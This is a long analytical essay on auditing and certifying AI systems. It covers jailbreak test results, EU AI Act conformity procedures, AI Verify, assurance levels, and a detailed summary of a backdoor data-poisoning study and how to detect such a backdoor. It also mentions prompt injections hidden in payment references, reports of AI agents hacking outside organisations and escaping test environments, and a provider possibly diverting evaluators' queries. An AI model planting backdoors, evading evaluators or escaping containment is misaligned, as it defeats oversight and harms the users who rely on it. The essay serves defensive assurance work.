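### Why certificates do not cover conversation

For text, the size of a change is usually the number of altered words. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies that a text classifier's decision will stay the same if an attacker replaces up to a certain number of tokens in a sentence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a certificate for two replacements in a 20-word message would cover about 19 billion messages, which is far more than anyone could test but a tiny fraction of all possible messages of that length. A paraphrase can replace nearly every word, so the certificate may not cover it. Somebody trying to extract a balance also doesn't need to start from a message the bank has certified.

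Certificates designed for jailbreaks have similar limits. The first was for SmoothLLM, a defence that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. It assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because the success of two well-known kinds of attack declined gradually as more characters changed. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability, but it estimates that probability from known attacks, so the estimate may not apply to new ones. The guarantee in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) again covers a limited number of token edits, and it applies to a decision between "safe" and "harmful".

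For the leak claim, the bank might get a more useful guarantee from ordinary software. If the database connection can fetch only the records of the customer who has logged in, nothing typed into the chat window will make it fetch another customer's. An engineer can check that rule in the code, although the check would not cover someone logging in with a stolen password.

### When a result expires

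A test result describes how one configuration responded to the attacks known at the time. Owotogbe and colleagues call for reassessment when the data, users, attacks, models or deployment conditions change. At the bank, a single new instruction to help customers who have forgotten their account numbers could invalidate the March result, even if the model company had changed nothing.

New tools can have a larger effect. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the coding test and 29.7% in the browser test. The attacks and scenarios also differed, so browsing alone may not explain the gap, but a result from one setting can't replace a test in the other. The bank would therefore need to run a new test if it let its assistant open web pages.

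The bank cannot see some changes. For example, the model company could start diverting certain requests to an older model, as Anthropic does, without altering the model the bank tested. After practitioners raised the issue of outside suppliers, Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement that audits identify the external models and services a system depends on and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. The bank could go further and require the model company by contract to announce such changes.

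Results also expire even when the system doesn't change, because attackers improve. Anthropic has periodically replaced the attacks in its browser test as newer models became resistant to the old ones. Rerunning the 5,000 saved attempts would not be enough for the bank, because all of them failed in March. The bank also needs new attacks, and a fixed expiry date would force it to look for them. Some proposals favour continuous auditing over a fixed expiry date.

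### What the test report must record

Another assessor can rely on a test only if the report contains enough detail to judge what was attacked and how hard the testers tried. Settings are easy to get wrong. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier system cards had let the model reason before answering, because a default had changed. This setting can change the results considerably. The stronger attack software succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5 with reasoning and 40.30% without it.

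A test result also depends on how the attacks were developed. In the June coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse than Mythos 5, but Gray Swan had trained its software against Sonnet 4.6, so the two results are not comparable.

A usable report would record:

- the claim, the threat model and any exclusions, such as instructions hidden in payment references
- the versions of the model, standing instructions, filter and tools, including any fallback model, and the settings actually in force
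- the testers' access and experience, and the hours, computing power and money they spent
- where the attacks came from, which systems the testers developed them on, and how many distinct ideas they represent
- what counted as one attempt, and the number of attempts and successes in each scenario
- the definition of success, who or what judged the replies, and how often judges disagreed
- empty replies, crashed runs and refusals of harmless requests
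- parts of the system that the testers could not examine
- the test dates, and the date or changes that would require a new test
- where an authorised assessor can obtain the complete logs and the attacks

Without a definition of a successful attack, a later dispute over whether one occurred can be impossible to settle. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

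## How official and voluntary procedures combine documents and tests

A bank that hires its own testers decides what they may see and whether to act on their report. Official procedures take some of these decisions away from the company. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk AI system must show that the system meets the legal requirements for it before selling it or putting it into use. This procedure is called a conformity assessment.

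The bank's assistant is probably not high-risk, but suppose the bank also has two systems that are. One is a tool it built to score credit applications, and the other is software it bought that flags callers whose voices sound distressed. The bank can approve the credit tool without any outside check, even though the tool can lead to someone being refused a mortgage. The supplier of the voice software will probably need an outside check.

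### Who assesses which system

Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in seven of them, including credit, hiring, education and border control, assess their own systems under a procedure called internal control. The eighth area is biometrics, which includes identifying people at a distance and inferring their emotions. A provider of a biometric system may assess it under internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law) or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise the provider needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated under EU law to assess conformity.

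That exception is of little use so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and covers providers' quality management systems. The others are still in development, so if the rules applied today, the supplier of the voice software would have to go to a notified body.

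The Act makes limited use of notified bodies because, according to its preamble, professional certifiers have experience mainly in product safety, and the risks in areas such as credit and hiring are different. The preamble describes this limit as suitable for an initial phase.

AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, follows the procedure in the law for that product, with the AI Act's requirements added.

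| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as the voice software | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as the credit tool | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

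These dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of July 2026 that amended the Act. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. A system already in use when the rules begin to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. The bank could therefore launch its credit tool in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never complete a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

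The amendment also settled a dispute about how AI in products is assessed. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out that the original Act let some manufacturers have the AI system examined without a check of the organisation behind it. The Commission's proposed amendment would have added that check but dropped the clauses on testing, so some products could have passed without anyone examining the AI itself. The final text requires the check of the organisation and keeps the testing clauses.

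### Annex VI: the provider checks itself

Internal control has three steps, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. For the credit tool, the bank would:

1. verify that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring AI, meets the Act's requirements
2. examine the technical file to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems
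3. verify that the way it developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool in use, match the file.

All three steps could be completed by reading documents alone. The duty to test comes from Article 9 of the Act, under which providers must check high-risk systems before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. The bank therefore has to produce test results, but it chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges whether the results are good enough. No outsider has to see any of this before the bank starts using the tool to make credit decisions.

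Self-assessment can still have some value. The bank knows more about the tool than an outside assessor could learn in a month, and its managers sign a declaration that makes the bank responsible for the tool's compliance. But employees may be reluctant to report a fault they find in step 2, because it could delay a launch that the whole department is waiting for.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, identify another weakness in Annex VI, which requires only one assessment and no later check that the provider follows its own procedures. This matters for a system that learns from its own decisions. A credit tool gets repayment data only from people who received loans, so if it wrongly rejects applicants from one district, it collects no evidence that would correct the mistake. The monitoring plan is supposed to catch such problems, but Annex VI only requires the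 bank to confirm once that the plan matches the file.

### Annex VII: a notified body checks the provider

The supplier of the voice software would apply to a notified body of its choice. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page gives the full procedure. The procedure's most important feature is the order in which the assessor gets evidence.

The notified body first assesses whether the supplier's quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It also examines the technical file. Where relevant, and as far as the task requires, it gets full access to the data the supplier used to train, validate and test the software, remotely if necessary.

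If the file leaves doubts, the notified body can require more evidence or more tests from the supplier. If it is not satisfied with the supplier's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". It can request access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means of checking, and it must give reasons for the request. Any access is still subject to the law on trade secrets.

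The last condition does not necessarily prevent the notified body from playing recordings to the finished software and counting the mistakes, because the Act separately requires the body to run its own tests. But the body would have only black-box access, which makes weaknesses harder to find.

A larger problem is how the notified body decides whether to run its own tests. It must do so when the supplier's tests do not satisfy it, and it will usually judge those tests by reading about them. This works for faults that are visible in the report, such as a sample of only 60 callers, but works badly when the report is accurate and the test was too easy, as with the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

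If the software passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which can carry conditions and, for systems in Annex III, lasts for up to four years. If it fails, the body must give detailed reasons for the refusal. A supplier whose system fails the data requirements must retrain it before applying again, which is especially expensive.

After approval, the notified body audits the supplier periodically. It can enter the premises where the supplier develops and tests the software, and may run additional tests during an audit. The supplier must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes that the supplier predicted and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exemption is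 practical, because nobody could reassess a system after every small adjustment, but it relies heavily on the supplier's prediction.

The AI Office is usually responsible for any outside assessment a high-risk system needs if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays for it.

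### Articles 91 and 92: documents first, then the model

General-purpose models, like the one the bank rents, don't need a conformity assessment before release. The AI Office supervises their providers instead. Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to request the documentation a provider has to keep and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance.

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for evaluating the model itself. The first is that the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess whether the provider complies. The second is the investigation of systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for instance through cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Under the second ground, the Office could start an evaluation even if the provider's paperwork were complete, for example if the scientific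 panel, a group of independent experts, warned it that a model was dangerous.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets out how an evaluation works. The Commission adopts a decision that specifies the kind of access, the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for:

- a connection for sending queries, with a minimum speed and capacity
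- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure on which the model runs
- the ability to inspect and alter the model's internal state during an interaction
- any level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

This is much more access than a notified body normally gets. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but the Commission can ask for weights without first trying every other method.

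The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. A provider that could read the evaluators' questions might train its model to answer them, or send them to a more careful version of the model. But without logs the provider has no record of its own to use in disputing a result, so the evaluators need to keep good records.

Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. The Commission may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through ordinary procurement. To judge their independence, it considers shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and protect confidential information, and the provider can submit reasoned objections to an appointment. The 12-month period may cause difficulty in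 a small field, because many of the people best able to test a leading model have recently worked for a company that makes one.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and it has made a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act.

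#### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the scientific panel has 60 members and that the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on its scientific work, including model testing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model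 after release. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a summary of their training data. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request, after which the company risks a fine.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. One question in the case is whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

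Companies answer all of these questions in writing. None of these accounts describes an evaluation under Article 92, so the Commission had apparently still not used its strongest testing power in late November. It is early, and the law envisages starting with documents in most cases. But outsiders cannot check the number of incidents at a company from a written reply. Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, which asks the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' declarations about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. The letter also asks the EU to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market if requests for information do not work.

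### AI Verify: process checks and a testing toolkit

Under Singapore's voluntary AI Verify framework, a company assesses its own system and can show the resulting report to customers or an outside assessor.

The process checks cover each of the framework's eleven principles, listing the desired outcomes, the processes that should lead to them, and examples of evidence. As evidence of human oversight, the bank might supply the policy that lets an employee overrule the credit tool.

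The accompanying software toolkit adds technical tests for three of the principles:

| Principle | What the test measures | What the process checks add |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Differences in error rates between groups | Why the company chose those groups and that measure |
| Explainability | How much each input contributes to the output | Whether the company can give users an explanation |
| Robustness | Performance on altered inputs | How the company plans for unexpected inputs |

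The original toolkit tests conventional models that classify items or estimate values from tables or images. It could test the credit tool but not the bank's assistant. For language models, the AI Verify Foundation offers a separate toolkit called Project Moonshot, which runs benchmarks and supports red-teaming.

AI Verify sets no pass mark. A company reports its results against the principles, and the reader decides whether a difference of four percentage points between men and women is acceptable. This makes the framework usable in many industries and countries, and avoids giving the impression that the government has approved a system. It also means two companies with very different results can both truthfully say they have used AI Verify.

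The robustness test for pictures adds blur, noise, fog or changes in brightness, which represent accidental changes, not deliberate attacks. The framework relies on process checks for security, so the bank would have to arrange its own red-teaming to test the leak claim.

### Four levels of assurance

Assessors rely partly on the company's word in all the EU procedures and in AI Verify. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to rate how much audits of the leading AI developers rely on it. The levels describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions, so a company could get a bad result at any level.

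Suppose a model company claims that it ran its safety tests on every model its staff use internally. At **level 1**, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. It would probably accept the company's list of models and check the test reports for those on it. Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as roughly the best current practice.

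At level 2, the auditor sees much more non-public information and examines the company as a whole. The auditor could interview engineers and compare the list with access logs and computing records. This would probably reveal an accidental omission, but a company determined to hide a model might still succeed.

At **level 3**, the auditor takes much less on trust because it has to consider that the company may be deceiving it. Matching records are then not enough, since the same company produced them all. At **level 4**, verification is continuous and has to withstand sophisticated deception. Rival governments would need something like this to enforce an agreement on AI.

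Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. The main technical difficulty is checking that nothing has been left out. To rule out a hidden model, an auditor would need to account for all the company's computing power, using measurements the company could not falsify. The available tools are far from able to do this, and cryptographic proofs of training are still too slow for the leading models.

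Somebody has to monitor a company's systems continuously, which is hard to organise. The monitor needs enough access to notice deception, without giving thieves an easy way to steal the model's weights. Few organisations could do this now, and a company would have to be willing to give them access.

#### Evaluators inside the company

One proposal for moving up the scale is embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's for an extended period. They can look at internal models, talk to staff and read documents as questions arise, instead of asking for a list of items at the start. They may also learn from staff about logs they wouldn't have known to request.

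The AI Office is considering the idea. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, announces an online workshop for January 2027 and lists open questions. These include whether evaluators should stay continuously, for a fixed term or at regular intervals, and whether they should see training data, incident records and models that the company never releases. It is also undecided what evaluators may publish, how long a company may delay publication, and whether a report must indicate where the company removed material and whether the removals affect the conclusions.

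Continuous access matters most for systems that change often. If the model company updates its model every month, an annual audit examines one version in twelve. An embedded evaluator could learn about the other eleven and decide which need new tests. But evaluators who spend a year with the same engineers may become reluctant to criticise them, which is why the Commission also asks about rotating individual evaluators and cooling-off periods.

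### The case for compulsory statistical testing

Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter argued in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), while the Act was still a draft, that the EU's procedures get the relation between documents and tests backwards. They say that a conformity assessment gives the public an illusion of trust if it does not establish how well a system works, and they call enacting such an assessment naive at best and grossly negligent at worst.

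Their alternative is TÜV Austria's method, in which a tester measures a system's performance on independent random samples from a precisely defined application. Doms worked at TÜV Austria, which has a commercial interest in compulsory testing because it is a certification company. Judged on its merits, the argument is fairly strong against Annex VI. The public sees that the credit tool complies with the AI Act, but only people who work for the bank have judged its test results.

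**Cost** is the most obvious reply. Jacobs and colleagues note that EU product policy tells legislators to choose the least onerous procedure that suits the product and its hazards. A statistical test becomes more onerous as the system's error rate gets closer to the limit. Suppose the voice software may wrongly flag at most 5% of calm callers. A tester who finds no more than 3 mistakes in 155 random calls from calm callers can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Software with a true rate of 1% would pass about 93% of the time, so a test this small is usually enough for a system well below the limit.

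Software with a true rate of 4% also meets the limit, but it would pass that test only about 13% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the tester would need roughly 2,700 calls. If the tester needed that many two-minute calls for each of ten accents, and three people listened to every call, the work would take about 2,700 hours and would have to be repeated after each major update. A large supplier could afford this, but a small one might not be able to, so the cost objection is partly valid for systems that only narrowly meet the limit.

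Some systems also lack a correct answer to test against. The bank finds out only after several years whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A random sample of applications therefore does not give a tester the credit tool's true error rate. Banks made lending decisions without this information long before AI. They would still lack it if providers were barred from using systems for important decisions when they can't measure whether the systems work, as Nessler and colleagues could suggest.

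Confidentiality is a weaker objection, because a statistical test of performance needs only inputs and outputs. It does not require access to the model's parameters, which a provider has good reason to protect and which the Act makes available only as a last resort. The supplier can keep the voice software on its own computers while the tester sends recordings and counts mistakes. This reveals much less than the training data and design documents that Annex VII already requires the supplier to hand over. It is more important to keep the tester's recordings confidential, because a supplier that obtained them in advance could train on them.

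Confidentiality matters more when assessors want to examine a model's internals or look for deliberate deception. One way to handle this is to combine deep access with duties of secrecy and security, as the rules for experts under Article 92 do.

The third reply is that **the law already provides for testing**, by providers under Article 9 and by notified bodies. National authorities can also examine a system after it goes on sale and obtain its documentation and datasets. It is therefore wrong to say that the Act treats testing as unrealistic. But these provisions don't guarantee what Nessler and colleagues asked for, because the provider sets the thresholds under Article 9, the notified body tests only "as appropriate", and authorities tend to investigate after a complaint.

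The proposal has its own limits. Random samples of ordinary use reveal little about resistance to attack. Jacobs and colleagues add that inspecting a changing or opaque system once is inconclusive unless inspectors also check the organisation that maintains it. For example, a voice system that passed on 2,700 calls in March could perform much worse by December if callers started using a new kind of headset and the supplier had no procedure for noticing the change.

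Compulsory testing by outsiders would therefore be most useful where Annex VI now requires none. The Commission can make that change without a new law, because Article 43 allows it to move uses such as credit and hiring to all or part of the notified-body procedure. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the work.

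## Why assessors need both kinds of expertise

Moving more systems to outside assessment would help only if the assessors had the right skills. An AI assessment needs people who can audit records and people who can attack systems, and these are usually different people with different training.

### Two sets of skills

Suppose an assessor has to check all three of the bank's claims about its assistant. A records auditor would read the model company's licences and decide whether they cover training. If the bank had fine-tuned the model on old customer chats, the auditor would ask what right it had to use customers' personal data for this. The auditor would also check whether the bank follows its own quality procedures, perhaps by picking twenty changes to the assistant's standing instructions and looking for the approval each should have. Interviewing takes skill too. An engineer asked whether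 the team follows the approval procedure will probably say yes, but might admit when describing the last urgent change that nobody approved it until a week later.

A tester designs experiments. To compare the assistant's answers in English and Portuguese, the tester has to make sure the Portuguese questions are not harder. Knowledge of machine learning helps the tester work out whether a bad answer came from the model, the standing instructions or the filter. Security experience helps the tester choose which attacks to try, such as hiding an instruction in a payment reference. The tester also needs statistics to work out how many attempts the claim requires and how much the result can vary by chance.

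A records auditor working alone may approve a weak test because its report is complete and matches the log. This could easily have happened with the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

A tester working alone may run a good test on the wrong thing. For example, the tester might spend two weeks attacking the assistant in the bank's app and find no leak, unaware that the bank also offers the assistant on a website with older instructions and no filter. The tester would have learned this in a few minutes from the bank's list of deployments.

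### Poisoned training data

Some faults are very hard to find unless auditors and testers share what they know. In data poisoning, an attacker adds documents to a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Often the attacker wants to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

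The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, which taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much data and on twice as much. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

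To check for the backdoor, they gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not succeed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

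The same was true when the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. If the bank hired a contractor to prepare its customer chats for fine-tuning, one dishonest employee there might be able to add enough poisoned examples for the attack to work.

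These models are much smaller than today's leading ones, and producing gibberish is easy to teach. More complicated behaviour might need more documents. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors added early in training survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

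#### What each specialist would miss

Suppose an auditor reviews the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. If documents average 1,000 tokens, there are 260 million of them, and about one in a million is poisoned. An auditor who read 1,000 at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding a poisoned one. A 95% chance would require reading about 3 million.

The paperwork could also be in order, because the attacker might have published the documents on an ordinary website that allows crawlers. Software that looks for gibberish would probably catch the documents in this experiment, but it could miss fluent text that teaches a model to give harmful answers.

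A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. There are a trillion possible three-word triggers in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and trying them all at a million queries a day would take more than 2,700 years. A close guess may give no clue, because the poisoned models in the fine-tuning experiments usually behaved normally when given a similar but incorrect trigger. They also did about as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests of ability.

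#### Using provenance records to direct the test

Records can reduce the tester's search to a manageable size. At the model company, the work might go as follows:

1. The auditor notices in the crawl log that 250 pages came from 40 websites, and finds that somebody registered all 40 in the same week.
2. The tester looks for phrases that are common on those pages and rare in the rest of the training data, and finds 30.
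3. The tester adds each phrase to 300 ordinary prompts and compares the answers with those to the unaltered prompts. This takes 9,300 queries.
4. If one phrase produces gibberish, the auditor searches the whole dataset for it and checks which other models were trained on the same documents.

The search can also begin with a test. If a customer reports that the assistant produced gibberish, the tester can find which words caused it, and the auditor can trace those words to their source.

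This method would not catch every attacker. Poisoned text on well-established websites would look less suspicious in the crawl log, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. They also cite research in which a model learned a response to a specific prompt that never appeared in its training data. A search for shared phrases could find nothing in that case.

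### How accreditation divides the work

Accreditation is formal recognition, usually by a national body, that an organisation is competent to do a particular kind of assessment. International standards set separate requirements for auditors, laboratories and certifiers:

| Standard | Whom it covers | Main competence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | Auditing a company's procedures and whether staff follow them |
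| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify management systems for AI | The same, with additional knowledge of AI |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Using valid methods and stating how uncertain the results are |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Evaluating evidence and deciding whether a product meets its requirements |

A management-system certificate could show that the model company has sound procedures for developing AI, but not that its model resists attack. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore prohibits companies from using the certification mark in a way that suggests it covers a product. A laboratory's results apply only to the items it tested, and the laboratory does not have to find out whether the bank's customers use the version it tested.

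ISO/IEC 17065 combines both kinds of work. A product certifier's testing must meet the relevant requirements of the laboratory standard, and its management system audits must meet those of the auditing standard. Someone who did not take part in the evaluation then makes the certification decision. This protects against evaluators becoming attached to their own conclusions, but the person deciding has to rely on reports, and so needs to understand both statistics and quality procedures.

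Attack testing does not fit the laboratory standard very well. Laboratories show their competence partly by getting the same result as other laboratories on the same sample, but a good attacker may be valuable because they find a weakness that everyone else missed.

### Article 31 and the supply of assessors

The AI Act requires notified bodies to have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31*. These staff must have experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI, data and data computing, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A notified body that outsources work also needs enough expertise of its own to evaluate that work.

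The article sets no minimum number of staff and does not mention experience of attacking systems. Staff must know about cybersecurity because it is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, but a person can know what the law requires without being able to break into a system.

Strict rules on independence make recruitment harder for notified bodies. Their assessors cannot be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and the bodies cannot offer consultancy that might conflict with their independence. A tester from an AI company could join a notified body but could not keep a second job advising developers.

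*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the July 2026 amendment, adds a list of codes that define which kinds of AI system each body may assess. The codes cover biometric systems, AI subject to product laws, and the underlying technologies. A body with long experience of lifts would therefore not automatically be allowed to assess the software that flags distressed callers.

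Mostly indirect evidence suggests a shortage of qualified bodies and people. The amendment's preamble attributes delays partly to the slow creation of national conformity assessment frameworks. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that approve bodies to assess AI medical devices. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026) reports that Germany's law implementing the AI Act passed the country's upper house only in July 2026, and that the TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, wants an efficient approval process set up quickly. The association's members would benefit from more compulsory testing, but they also know how long it takes to prepare for this work.

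Regulators also have few specialists. The EU unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The amendment allows bodies already approved under some product laws to assess high-risk AI in those products, subject to conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products begin to apply. It could help manufacturers who want an early assessment, but bodies that want to do this work after the deadline will need approval under the AI Act itself.

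### What practitioners think an audit needs

Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 publications to identify what an audit of AI robustness should include. They selected 74 and derived 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement and added a 44th, on outside suppliers, in response to their comments.

The final list covers both kinds of evidence. One requirement is for records of where data came from and how it was processed, and another is for auditors to test the model with attacks and other difficult conditions. A third is for a combination of skills, including machine learning, security, law and auditing. If the team lacks a necessary skill, it should state how this limits its conclusions. Each of these three requirements received agreement from 104 of the 128 practitioners (81%), about the same as the average for the whole list.

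The survey is weaker evidence than it appears from the numbers. The researchers invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn and received 143 replies. Of the 128 people whose answers they used, 57% were aged 18 to 24 and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Only 42 had taken part in an AI robustness audit or assessment. It is also easy to agree that an audit should involve people with relevant expertise.

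Nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits, so it is unclear whether they would help auditors find more faults. Researchers could test this by planting faults in a system and asking several teams to audit it, some with the requirements and some without.

### Could one kind of evidence be enough?

It is reasonable to rely on testing alone for many claims about ordinary performance, provided that the test sample represents the calls the voice software will receive. If the software makes few mistakes on a large random sample of such calls, its users may not care how well its maker keeps records. But no test of the finished software can show whether its maker had permission to use the training recordings, and a random sample is very unlikely to contain an attacker's secret trigger.

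Brundage and colleagues add that tests of individual models and systems miss risks from a company's hardware and management. A company can also cause harm with a model it uses only internally, and testers cannot examine a model they do not know exists.

Another option is to rely on documents and make companies pay for the harm if their claims are false. This would cost less than testing every system, and it leaves the checking to the company, which has the best access. Liability can be effective when the records are good, as in the lawsuit over pirated books that Anthropic settled. It is less effective when the company doesn't know about a fault. A model company with poisoned training data could honestly declare that its model has no backdoor. The threat of damages might persuade it to look for one, but only if it expected that victims could trace the harm. A customer who loses money after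 a leak may never find out that the thief got the account details from the assistant.

If companies were liable for serious harm, some could not afford to pay for it and would need insurance. Insurers would want to know how likely the harm was, and Brundage and colleagues list them among the groups that need a reliable way to verify a company's safeguards. Liability would therefore increase the demand for testing.

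The best argument for using only one kind of specialist is that AI tools could supply the missing skills. A lawyer could ask an AI agent to attack the assistant, and a security tester could ask one to read the licences. AI software can also read all 260 million documents in the poisoning example, where people could read only a sample. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures where feasible, and suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive for auditors to see directly.

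An assessor still needs to check whether the tool has done the job well, and one way is to plant known faults. If the tool finds all 60 poisoned documents that the assessor has added, the assessor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar documents. But the planted documents have to be realistic, and a lawyer who has never studied data poisoning would probably create ones that are too easy to find. A model company's own model is also a poor choice for auditing that company.

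AI tools already let a small team do work that once needed a large one. They are less able to replace the specialist who decides what to look for and recognises a misleading result. This could change as the tools improve, and testing them on planted faults would be a good way to measure any change.

### One team or several organisations

In a single mixed team, the auditor who notices the 40 suspicious websites can tell the tester the same day. The team can also change its plan without renegotiating a contract. But the employer has to pay lawyers, statisticians and security testers all year, even if it needs some of them for only a few weeks.

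A notified body can instead subcontract part of the work to a laboratory. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 33 AI Act Subsidiaries of notified bodies and subcontracting*, the laboratory must meet the requirements of Article 31, and the notified body remains fully responsible for the work. The provider must also agree to the subcontracting, which protects its trade secrets but could let it reject a laboratory known for finding serious faults.

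The greater practical risk is that the contract specifies the tests before the auditors have read the records. If the laboratory finishes in week two and the auditors discover the suspicious websites in week five, there may be no time or money left to test for a backdoor.

In a consortium, several organisations combine their skills for more than one assessment. TRUSTIFAI, for example, described in APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), is a joint venture between TÜV Austria, a software research centre and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz. It offers independent assessment and certification of AI systems. Partners who regularly work together can agree on methods and learn what information each needs. But any partner can have a conflict of interest, for instance if a research institute also develops AI for the company being assessed. The partners also have to decide who is responsible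 for the final conclusion if they disagree.

Most notified bodies would probably do best with a small mixed team that plans the assessment and makes the judgement, and an outside laboratory that carries out specialised attacks. At least one team member should know enough about testing to challenge the laboratory's methods. The contract should reserve perhaps a third of the laboratory's time for tests that the auditors request after reading the records.
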